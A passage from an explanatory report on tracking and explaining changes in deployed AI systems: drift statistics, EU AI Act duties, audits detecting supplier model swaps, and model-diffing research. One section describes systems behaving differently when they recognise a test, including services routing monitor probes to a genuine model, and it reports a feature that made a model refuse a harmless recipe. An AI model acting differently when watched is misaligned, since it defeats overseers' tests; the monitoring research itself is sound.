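The results do not support the paper's further claim that operators cannot rely on a detector's performance to warn them of less faithful explanations. The fixed detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed frauds and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over the same periods. As Ozechi acknowledges, performance and fidelity declined together, so an operator watching the F1 score would have had a warning.

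The preprint is also inconsistent about the retrained detectors. It describes each one as trained on a single period when explaining the method, but as trained on all the data up to that period when comparing old and new explanations. If the second description is correct, the first retrained detector would share 86% of its training data with the fixed one, and the last would share 60%. Detectors trained only on recent data might differ more from the fixed one, which might widen the gap.

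Even new explanations left out a great deal. The top five features accounted for only 17% to 18% of the total importance that ExIFFI assigned in the fixed detector, and replacing them changed the score by 3% to 4%. A bank that gave customers "the five main reasons" from such a model would leave out most of what produced the score.

Ozechi used one dataset, one family of models and one explanation method, and four periods are too few to rule out a gap that grows slowly. Ozechi also only applied the old model's explanations to new models' decisions. A lender answering a complaint may instead use today's model to explain last year's decision. That could be just as misleading, and the lender can avoid it by saving the original explanation or the model that produced it.

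### Advice that stays valid after retraining

Researchers call advice on how to get a different decision *recourse*. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, designed a method for finding advice that is more likely to survive an update. An ordinary method looks for the smallest change that would lead the current model to approve the application. Theirs considers a whole range of models close to the current one and looks for a change that works even for the least favourable of them. In simplified form, it chooses the new application x′ that minimises

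(worst error over all nearby models at x′) + λ × (cost of moving from x to x′)

Here x is the original application, an "error" is a failure to approve, and λ sets the weight given to the applicant's effort.

If the invented lender expects retraining to raise the threshold by up to 4,000, robust advice would be to reach an income of 46,000. The applicant would then have qualified in October. But they would have needed a rise of 8,000 instead of 4,000, and someone who reached 42,000 in April, before the retraining, would not have applied even though the lender would have approved the loan. Upadhyay and colleagues prove that the extra effort their advice requires has an upper limit, but that limit can still be too high for a particular applicant. The method also depends on a good guess about future models, and the advice would fail if the threshold moved to 47,000.

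A bigger margin is less dependable with neural networks, whose decisions can change irregularly between similar cases. Black, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, found that advice often failed after small changes in training, such as a different random starting point or the removal of a single example. Advising a larger change did not reliably solve the problem. Looking for cases around which the model's output varied little worked better.

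An applicant may prefer to know both numbers. The lender could say that 42,000 would be enough under the current model and that 46,000 would leave some margin in case an update raises the threshold, and let the applicant decide whether to wait.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers that develop AI systems and the deployers that use them. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, while Annex I covers products such as medical devices and lifts. The lender's scoring model would normally count as high-risk, but Annex III does not list office purchasing.

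Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and spot situations that may lead to a *substantial modification*. Such a modification is a change the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. It is hard to see how logs could reveal one without identifying the system state, but Article 12 does not explicitly require a state identifier.

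The article lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the six items in the decision record go beyond the wording of the Act. Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

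These logging duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus (available on EUR-Lex), citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products listed in Annex I. Systems already in service before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

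Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

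The starting date for Article 86 is uncertain. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains it, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. On a plain reading, the right is therefore already in force. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The exemption for systems already in service also refers to the whole Act, so it may cover Article 86. A rejected applicant might struggle to enforce the right before December 2027.

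Article 86 concerns the decision the lender took, so an explanation from a later model would be a poor answer to a request. The article does not require advice on how to get a different result, so the lender's figure of 42,000 goes beyond what the Act requires. The article also sets no deadline for requesting an explanation. The invented applicant returned seven months after the first rejection, and a provider that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum could have deleted the March logs by then.

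## Detecting that behaviour has changed

Records help explain a decision once somebody asks about it. To detect a change before anyone complains, the operator has to test the system regularly and monitor the real cases it handles.

### Running a fixed set of tests

The invented company could monitor its purchasing agent as follows:

1. Collect 300 requests from past orders and write down which purchases would be acceptable for each. Include the goggles request and some that should exceed the spending limit.
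2. Build a copy of the marketplace with a frozen catalogue, so that sellers who rewrite their listings can't affect the results.
3. Run the set several times on the baseline to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed.
4. Run it on a schedule, and again after every known change, such as a new model or an edited instruction.
5. Compare the results with the baseline case by case as well as in total, because ten new errors can cancel out ten corrected ones.

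For each run, the company should use a temporary copy of the agent's current state and delete it afterwards. Otherwise the agent would store the test orders in its memory and follow them as examples the next time. The company should also keep the test requests private. If staff adjust the agent's instructions until it passes, or the supplier trains a model on the requests, the score will rise even if real purchases get no better.

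### Separating input, concept and behavioural drift

A fixed set of test cases can't show that staff have started to ask for different things, so the company also needs to watch live requests and their outcomes, such as returned goods and complaints. Together, the test results, requests and outcomes help to distinguish input drift (different cases), concept drift (different correct answers) and *behavioural drift* (a gradual change in the system's responses to the same kind of case).

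| | Fixed tests | Live inputs | Live outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Same results | Different | Error rates stay the same for each kind of case, but the total may change with the mix |
| Concept drift | Same results, marked against the old answers | Same | More errors on familiar kinds of case |
| Behavioural drift | Different results | Same | Better, worse or unchanged |

Suppose the laboratory adopts a rule that all goggles must resist fogging. A request for goggles looks the same as before and the agent buys the same pair, but the purchase is now wrong. This is concept drift, and the agent will keep passing the old test until someone corrects the list of acceptable purchases. Changes such as a model swap produce the same pattern as behavioural drift, but all at once. Several kinds of drift can happen together, so the table is a starting point for an investigation.

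Concept drift is the hardest of the three to confirm because doing so requires correct answers for recent cases. In the fraud study described earlier, Ozechi trained a program to tell older transactions from newer ones. It was right 68% to 70% of the time, and adding labels that showed which transactions were fraudulent improved this by at most one percentage point. If the signs of fraud had changed, the labels should have helped, but only 3% to 4% of the transactions were fraudulent, so even a real change could have raised the overall accuracy only slightly. The result is therefore weak evidence that the signs of fraud had stayed the same.

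### Measuring a difference

For inputs that are numbers, such as order values, a common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = the largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| over all x

F₁(x) is the share of baseline cases with a value of x or less, and F₂(x) is the same share for recent cases. Suppose 60% of the company's orders in March were for 50 euros or less, compared with 35% in October. If this is the largest gap at any amount, D is 0.25. With n and m cases in the two groups, a difference is significant at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)). For 400 orders in each month, the threshold is 0.096, so order values have clearly changed.

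In large samples, even a very small shift can be statistically significant. With as many transactions as in Ozechi's study, a D of about 0.006 would be enough. His largest values, between 0.157 and 0.225, were real shifts, but many of the other "significant" features may have barely moved. Testing 376 features at the 5% level would also flag about 19 by chance. An operator should therefore decide how large a shift must be to be worth investigating.

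For the agent's outputs, counting errors is the simplest comparison, but it misses changes that leave the number of errors the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the outputs themselves. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is larger when outputs resemble others from the same system more than they resemble outputs from the other one:

MMD = average similarity within the old outputs + average similarity within the new outputs − 2 × average similarity between old and new outputs

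Gao and colleagues measure how similar two text answers are by counting the positions where they have the same token. For a simple choice, the similarity can be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the agent used to choose stapler A in 70% of runs and stapler B in 30%, and now chooses each half the time. Two old answers match with probability 0.58, two new ones with probability 0.50, and an old and a new one with probability 0.50. MMD is then 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

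To check whether chance could explain a value this large, the tester pools all the outputs, splits them at random into two groups and calculates MMD again. The tester repeats this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the observed one. This procedure, called a permutation test, doesn't need any assumption about how the outputs are distributed.

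### How many cases a test needs

A small rise in errors takes a surprisingly large number of cases to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after a change, the number of cases needed in each state is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 to 80% *power*, the probability of detecting a real change. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% requires 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or about 3,800 cases per state. Detecting a rise from 2% to 10% would require only about 135 per state.

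The company's 300 requests are therefore enough to catch a serious fault but not a slight decline. Running each request 13 times would give 3,900 results, but this would measure the system's performance on those 300 requests more precisely and show little about its performance on others.

The formula assumes different cases in each state. Testing the same cases in both states requires fewer cases because most give the same result and cancel out. If a change causes new errors in 1.2% of cases and corrects old ones in 0.2%, about 1,100 cases would be enough to detect the same one-point rise.

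### Testing again and again

A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the company runs an independent test every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. On average, there would be 2.6 false alarms a year. Staff who investigate several alarms and find nothing may start to ignore them.

The company could divide the 5% among the 52 tests and use a level of about 0.1% each week. This keeps the yearly risk below 5%, but each test then needs about 8,400 cases per state to keep its power, more than twice as many as before. This method also wastes information, because a slight rise in errors for six weeks in a row is suspicious even if no single week is.

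A *cumulative-sum chart* adds up such small signs. Let xₜ be the number of errors in week t, and k a value between the normal number and the number that would cause concern. The running total is:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. Suppose staff check 200 orders a week. They expect four errors at a rate of 2% and six at 3%, so they set k to 5, the midpoint, and choose 7 for h. If they find 4, 6, 7, 5, 7, 7 and 6 errors over seven weeks, C goes 0, 1, 3, 3, 5, 7, 8 and triggers an alarm in the seventh week. No single week was remarkable, since even at a 2% rate seven or more errors would occur about one week in nine. With these settings, the chart would give a false alarm about once in three years and would take seven or eight weeks on average to detect a rise to 3%. A higher limit would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

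The chart will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. A sequential test can limit the chance of ever giving one. The company starts with a score of 1. After each checked order, it multiplies the score by the probability of that result at a 3% error rate, divided by the probability at a 2% error rate. An error multiplies the score by 0.03 / 0.02 = 1.5, and a correct order multiplies it by 0.97 / 0.98, or about 0.99. The company raises an alarm when the score reaches 20.

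If the true rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97 / 0.98) = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check the score after every order without raising the false-alarm risk above 5%. If the rate was already 3% when the test began, the score would reach 20 after about 1,400 orders on average.

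This guarantee depends on a correct figure for the normal error rate. The score also falls steadily while the agent works well. After 5,000 orders with a 2% error rate, it would typically be below 0.0001, so the test would take longer to detect a later rise in errors. The cumulative-sum chart avoids this because its total never falls below zero, so it suits continuous monitoring better. The sequential test is useful after a known change, when the company wants to know whether the agent now performs worse and to stop checking as soon as the answer is clear.

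### Noticing that a supplier has changed the model

A company that rents a model from a supplier can use similar tests to check the supplier. It can compare the model's current answers with those it recorded earlier or, if the model's parameters are public, with answers from a copy on its own machines.

Gao and colleagues tested this approach on models they had altered themselves. One alteration was *quantisation*, which stores parameters with fewer digits to reduce costs. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, their test had a median power of 77.4%. In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the published versions. Some services differed from the published version about as much as an entirely different model would. Each audit cost less than $1.

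Changes are much harder to detect by reading the answers without this kind of statistical comparison. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that text classifiers did no better than chance at telling a quantised model from the original, although similar classifiers could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

Later methods use less text, which makes frequent checks practical. The table shows the data each one uses and its main result. AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

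| Method | What it observes | Main result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison, 2024 | Up to 50 tokens per answer | 77.4% median power | Under $1 per audit |
| Log-probability tracking, 2025 | Probabilities of the first token | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Border inputs, 2026 | The first token | AUC 0.9 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| Tool choices, 2026 | Which of several similar tools the model calls | Detected all 630 swaps | 1,000 requests per audit |
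| Simple choices, 2026 | Picks from a list of letters, numbers or colours | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

The results aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed. The last two rows look better partly because the task was to detect the replacement of a whole model, which is much easier than detecting a slight adjustment.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities it assigns to possible first tokens. Training a model on even one extra example usually shifts these probabilities a little. On slightly altered models, the method's AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the 2024 text comparison. A short algebra exam scored 0.878, and chance could explain the difference between that and 0.915, but the exam would cost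 $332 a year to run hourly. The method's main limitation is that only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, reported the probabilities.

A second method from the same group, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), removes this requirement. It uses "border inputs", short prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. Even when the model is set to always pick the most likely token, tiny rounding differences make it alternate between the two. After a small change to the model's parameters, one token appears every time. At a cost of $2.20 a year, the next best text-only method had an AUC of 0.61. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 services they searched.

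Both methods found apparent changes in commercial services. Log-probability tracking flagged 37 changes across 189 services over more than four months, 34 of them involving models with public parameters. None of the four suppliers the researchers contacted confirmed a specific change. Border inputs revealed 8 lasting changes across 53 services over 23 days. One of these matched a public notice from Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

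These methods test so often that they can raise many false alarms. An hourly test at the 5% level would give about 438 a year for each service. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored live services, they therefore reported a change only if the test score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. They probably missed some small changes as a result.

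### Changed models and changed instructions

An agent's supplier may add its own instructions to every request, which can change the wording of the answers even when the model stays the same. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's choices between tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs. Each of 20 tasks runs 50 times, and a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test compares the choices. The method distinguished every pair among 36 small models with public parameters and every pair among nine OpenAI models.

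When Wang and colleagues added hidden instructions without changing the model, their test raised an alarm in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for the text comparison by Gao and colleagues. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares a service with a genuine copy of the model. When Wang and colleagues tried this method, it raised an alarm in 53% of cases. This comparison covered only five models.

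Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, audited resellers that pass requests on to a model's official supplier. They asked five "pick a number" questions 50 times each and compared the answers with a stored set from the official service, because models differ in the answers they give most often. They tested all 240 ways of swapping one of 16 recent models for another. Even the swap that was hardest to detect was clearly distinguishable from honest service, with a mean p-value of about 0.005. However, the test often raised an alarm when the model was genuine but its settings had changed. For GPT-6 Sol, it did so in every audit after a large change, such as a new persona in the instructions.

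Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the customer wants to know. A customer who accuses a reseller of substituting a cheaper model needs a test that ignores changes in instructions. The invented company wants to know about anything that could affect its purchases, and a hidden instruction could affect them as easily as a new model. A sensitive test would suit it better. If the test detected a change, the company could then run its own 300 requests to see whether the change matters.

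A change can also affect only some requests, either because the supplier sends them to a different model or because of a fault. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite a fault at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak and went undetected for weeks. Miao and colleagues have a method for estimating the share of requests that go to a substitute model. In simulations where half the requests went to the substitute, the estimates were typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200. They have not yet tested the method on a live service.

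### Separating changes in the model from changes in the test data

A fixed test set gradually becomes less representative of real work, so operators have to replace some of its cases. If they update the model at the same time, they can separate the effects of the two changes with two measures that Burgon and colleagues proposed. Learning measures how much the update improves performance on the new data, and potential measures how much the old model's performance drops when the data change.

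Their third measure, *retention*, shows how well the updated model still performs on earlier datasets. It is a weighted average:

retention = w₀ × S(new model | dataset 0) + w₁ × S(new model | dataset 1) + …, up to the dataset before the current one

The weights add up to 1, and each dataset's weight is about 61% of the weight of the next newer one. For example, a model that scores 0.80, 0.78 and 0.60 on three earlier datasets, from newest to oldest, has a retention of about 0.76. Low retention matters if the kinds of case in the old datasets still occur.

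Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on an X-ray classifier that they updated four times. Each update used images from 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing, half of them with the disease. They changed the mix of hospital collections and X-ray equipment between updates, and repeated the whole experiment 25 times.

In the first experiment, patients from one population gradually replaced those from another. Performance and retention stayed fairly stable. Potential peaked when the second population first appeared, and learning rose with it. In the second experiment, the researchers let the updates alter only the last layer of the model. Retention remained stable, so the model had kept what it learned from the old patients. But it could not adapt fully to the new ones, so performance fell gradually and learning was always lower than potential.

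The third experiment introduced one new population at the first update and another at the third. Performance was highest after the second update, when potential was lowest, which suggests that the high score came mostly from easier test data. After the third update, performance fell slightly but retention rose, because training on harder cases had also improved the model on earlier ones. Someone who looked only at performance would have preferred the second version.

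Some of these findings are less informative than they appear. If performance is stable, learning and potential are equal by definition, so the useful information is their size. If both are near zero, little has changed, but if both are 0.1, the old model would have lost 0.1 on the new patients and the update made up for it.

The researchers also created the shifts and kept the share of patients with the disease constant, which hospitals can't do. The invented company should keep the old state and the old test set whenever it replaces either, and run all four combinations of old and new state with old and new test set.

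### What fixed tests miss

A fixed test set is unlikely to reveal rare harms. Suppose the agent sends an order to a fraudulent seller once in 10,000 purchases. At 400 orders a day, this would happen about every 25 days, but a test with 1,000 randomly chosen cases would have less than a 10% chance of including one. If a test with n cases finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so it takes about 30,000 clean cases to show that a harm is rarer than 1 in 10,000. The company can make such failures more likely by adding fake listings to the test catalogue. It would then learn whether the agent can be deceived, but not how often this will happen in practice.

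Short tests also miss faults that appear only after long use, such as the refund agent's sudden change of behaviour or the loss of rules in summaries. The company should start some tests from saved copies of long sessions and run others for many orders in a row. The cheapest checks on suppliers examine only the first token of a model's answer, so they can miss changes that appear later in the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that a supplier could make a model's answers shorter without affecting the first token.

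A system may also behave differently when it detects a test. A service that receives the letter "x" every hour can easily identify the sender as a monitor and pass those requests to the genuine model. Miao and colleagues leave this problem to future work, while Zhu and colleagues designed their test to avoid recognisable patterns. A language model could also change its behaviour in response to signs that a request is artificial, such as a made-up company name or a catalogue that never changes.

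The company can make its tests harder to recognise by using real past requests and spreading them through the day. It should also have staff check a random sample of live orders, because those results don't depend on whether the agent can recognise a test. If the agent does well on the fixed test set but makes more errors on similar live orders, the company has reason to suspect that the agent recognises the tests or that the test answers are out of date.

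## Explaining what changed and why

A failed test shows that a system's results have changed. The people responsible still have to find out how the new state differs from the old one and what caused the difference. Comparing the two versions is usually enough to find the difference. A lender might learn this way that its retrained model gives more weight to income, but the cause could be new training data, an altered setting or a programming error. To identify the cause, someone generally has to undo a change and see whether the old result returns.

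### Splitting a change into parts

Suppose a lender sorts its applicants into employees and self-employed people. In March, each group made up half of the applicants, and the lender approved 80% of employees and 40% of the self-employed. By October, the lender had retrained its model. Employees now made up 40% of applicants and the self-employed 60%, and the lender approved 75% of employees and 35% of the self-employed.

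- March applicants, March rates: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60%
- October applicants, March rates: 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56%
- October applicants, October rates: 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 35 = 51%

Overall approval fell by 9 points, of which 4 came from changes in the applicants and 5 from changes in the model. Economists have long made similar calculations, such as the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) relates to changes in a model's performance.

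The split can depend on the order of calculation. It doesn't in this example, because approval fell by the same 5 points in both groups. But suppose the new model had still approved 80% of employees and only 30% of the self-employed, so overall approval fell by 10 points to 50%. Changing the applicants first would attribute 4 points to them and 6 to the model, while changing the model first would attribute 5 points to each. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values, the game theory idea behind SHAP, to divide a change among several shifts. With two factors, this means averaging both orders, which attributes 4.5 points to the applicants and 5.5 to the model. The average is a convention, so the lender should state which method it used.

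Attributing all 5 points to the model also assumes that the applicants within each group stayed the same. If self-employed applicants had lower incomes in October, the March model would have rejected more of them. The lender can check this by running the March model on the October applications. If it approved 78% of employees and 38% of the self-employed, overall approval would be 54%. Changes within the groups would then account for 2 of the 5 points and the model for the other 3. The calculation still doesn't show why the retrained model is stricter.

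### Comparing versions of a tabular model

For a model that uses columns of data such as income and age, the lender can calculate feature attributions for the same applications under both versions. Each version needs its own attributions because an old model's explanations describe a retrained model less faithfully.

The lender should also keep the reference data fixed. Many attribution methods compare an applicant with an average one. In a simple scoring model, the contribution of income is:

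contribution = weight × (applicant's income − average income)

Suppose the weight is 0.5 points per 1,000 of income, the applicant earns 38,000 and the average is 40,000. Income then contributes −1 point. If the average rises to 44,000, the contribution becomes −3, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. If the lender keeps the old average and retraining raises the weight to 0.6, the contribution moves from −1 to −1.2, and this shift is due only to the change in the model.

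Even with fixed data, a large change in attributions can be harmless. Annual income and monthly salary contain almost the same information, so retraining can shift weight from one to the other while leaving nearly every decision the same.

A continually learning system has no two releases to compare, but a program can keep a running attribution. Whenever the correct answer to a case becomes known, the program replaces one feature with its value from another recent case and measures how much the error increases. It then updates the feature's importance:

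new importance = (1 − α) × old importance + α × increase in error

A small α makes the running estimate steady but slow to react. If α is 0.01 and a feature's true importance jumps from 0.10 to 0.30, the estimate reaches only about 0.23 after 100 cases.

Another approach is to compare rules. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that turns each path through a decision tree into a set of inequalities. To find advice that works in two versions of a model, the tool combines the inequalities from both trees and keeps only the solutions that satisfy them all.

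To imitate retraining, State and colleagues split a public dataset on adult income in half and trained a small decision tree on each half. Both trees classified a 61-year-old man as earning 50,000 dollars or less. The table shows the capital gains that would have changed the result if his age and education did not decrease and his other fixed characteristics stayed the same.

| Tree | Lower range | Upper range |
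|---|---|---|
| First | 5,095.5 to 5,316.5 | Above 7,055.5 |
| Second | 5,119.0 to 5,316.5 | Above 7,073.5 |
| Both | 5,119.0 to 5,316.5 | Above 7,073.5 |

A gain of 5,100 would therefore have been enough for the first tree but not for the second. If the lender has kept both versions, the tool identifies exactly which advice no longer works, but it doesn't guarantee that any advice will work under a third version.

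The trees came from two halves of one dataset, so the example shows how the method works but not how much real retraining changes a model. For other kinds of model, the tool needs a *surrogate*, a decision tree trained to imitate the original model. One surrogate agreed with its original in 92% of cases. When two surrogates differ by as little as these trees, the difference may come from imperfect imitation rather than from the models.

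### Comparing the internals of two language models

An update can slightly alter billions of parameters, so a list of the altered numbers would explain little. Researchers instead compare *activations*, the numbers a model calculates while it processes text. They call this *model diffing*, after the diff tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed. Most experiments compare a model before and after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

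The simplest method subtracts one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this as follows:

1. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning.
2. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer.
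3. They translated this difference into the words most closely associated with it.
4. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote, which exaggerated the effect of the fine-tuning. This technique is called *steering*.

One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. The translated words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

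The team tested 33 fine-tuned models. A GPT-5 agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of them. The best agent without the results could ask 50 questions and succeeded with 39%. To check that the difference mattered, the team replaced that part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. They tried this on three models. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Fine-tuning had apparently made these two models activate representations of its subject even when it was irrelevant.

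This makes narrow fine-tuning unusually easy to detect. When the team mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents generally failed to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Broad training for conversation left little or no trace. A supplier's update is likely to involve many kinds of data, so the 91% figure is weak evidence of how well the method would explain such an update.

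*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) had more success with mixed data. The method compares a model's *logits*, the scores it gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities, before and after fine-tuning. At each position in a sample of ordinary text, it lists the tokens whose scores rose most, then finds the tokens that appear most often in these lists. It found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. On models with planted biases, it found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

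A variant of the method separates several changes by grouping tokens that tend to rise together. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model that had learned false facts about cake baking and about comments in computer code. One group of tokens was about baking, another was mostly about code, and a third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters. These fragments came from the headings of the training documents, but someone who didn't know that might have searched for a behaviour that did not exist.

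### Shared feature dictionaries

A *crosscoder* gives a more detailed comparison. It is a separate program that learns a dictionary of features, each of which may correspond to a concept such as "the user has stated something false". For each text, a feature has one strength, fⱼ, which applies to both models, but it has a different direction in each:

- old model's activations ≈ sum of fⱼ × (old direction of feature j)
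- new model's activations ≈ sum of fⱼ × (new direction of feature j)

Each sum also includes a constant. If the old direction has zero length, the feature seems to exist only in the new model.

A concept can appear new in the changed model even though the old model already represented it. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two causes of this error. The original crosscoder training method penalises long directions, so it can shrink a weak feature in the old model to zero. The old model may also represent the same concept through a combination of other dictionary entries, which makes one shared concept look like separate ones.

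Their test takes a supposedly new feature and finds the scale at which it best fits each model's activations. The old model's scale divided by the new model's is close to 0 if the feature is new and close to 1 if both models share it. When the team compared a small Gemma model before and after training for conversation, most of the 3,176 features that appeared new under the original method failed the test. A different training method, which keeps only the strongest features active for each batch of text, largely solved the problem.

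Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the output by adding them to the old model's activations and passing the result through the remaining layers of the new model. Adding every feature closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over full answers, and 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. But over full answers, adding the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reproduce closed slightly more of the gap than adding the features did, so an auditor who read every dictionary entry would still miss much of what had changed.

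Crosscoders can also compare models with different designs, which matters when a supplier replaces one model with another. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model. They found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B linked to support for the Chinese Communist Party, and one in a Llama model linked to American exceptionalism. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found an unexpected feature that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model tried to reproduce protected texts but mostly made them up.

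Most of the features that seemed exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for initial screening. The results also varied with the random starting point. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three training runs with the same settings, but the American one appeared in only two. The method worked less well in early trials comparing models before and after fine-tuning, which seriously limits its use for an operator who wants to examine an update. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a version designed for narrow fine-tuning.

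None of these dictionaries can show where a feature came from. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether the features they found came from explicit training or from an accident in the data. Minder and colleagues' method can't distinguish a concept the model learned during fine-tuning from one it already had but now uses in different situations.

### Comparing answers alone

A much simpler method is to ask both models the same questions and compare the answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model described the differences between each pair of answers, and a program grouped similar descriptions. A language model then summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model uses more tables", and another judged the hypotheses on 500 fresh prompts.

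Kempf and colleagues tried this on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer preview used tables in 13.9% of answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable version, and used mathematical notation about twice as often. Google had not documented either change. A second method, which analysed the answers with a dictionary of features from a separate model, was about as accurate, but its descriptions were less useful to a reader. It described the increase in tables as an increase in vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table.

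Both methods failed on a model fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman. They correctly detected that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, but this was a side effect of the fine-tuning. The researchers later found that the assumption had never appeared in the answers. Few of the prompts gave the model any reason to reveal it. Access to the model's internals might have helped, though the researchers did not test this.

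### Tracing a change to training data

A developer can directly measure how a group of training examples affected a model by training it again without them. Suppose retraining raised the invented lender's minimum income for a loan from 42,000 to 45,000, and the new data included six months of loans from a recession. If the lender retrains without those loans and the minimum comes to 42,500, the loans account for about 2,500 of the increase. The lender should repeat both versions of the training with several random starting points, because the starting point can also change the minimum.

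Retraining for every example would be far too expensive. *Influence functions* estimate the result from the existing model:

change in error on a case after removing example z ≈ (1/n) × g(case)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient g measures how the error on an example would change if each parameter increased slightly, and H measures how quickly the gradients change. The product is large when the removed example had pushed the parameters in a direction that strongly affects the case.

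The formula assumes that training had reached a stable minimum and that removing one example would move the parameters only slightly. Neither assumption is quite true of a large neural network. An operator can use the estimates to choose a suspicious group of examples, but should confirm the group's effect by retraining without all of it. Even accurate estimates for single examples can mislead. If the data contain two copies of a bad record, removing either one may change almost nothing because the other remains.

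### Removing a memory and replaying the decision

The purchasing company can't retrain its rented model, but an engineer can replay the goggles order with and without the note about cheap options. Suppose the agent buys the cheapest goggles in 70 of 100 replays with the note and 20 of 100 without it. Then the note raised the rate by 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38 to 62.

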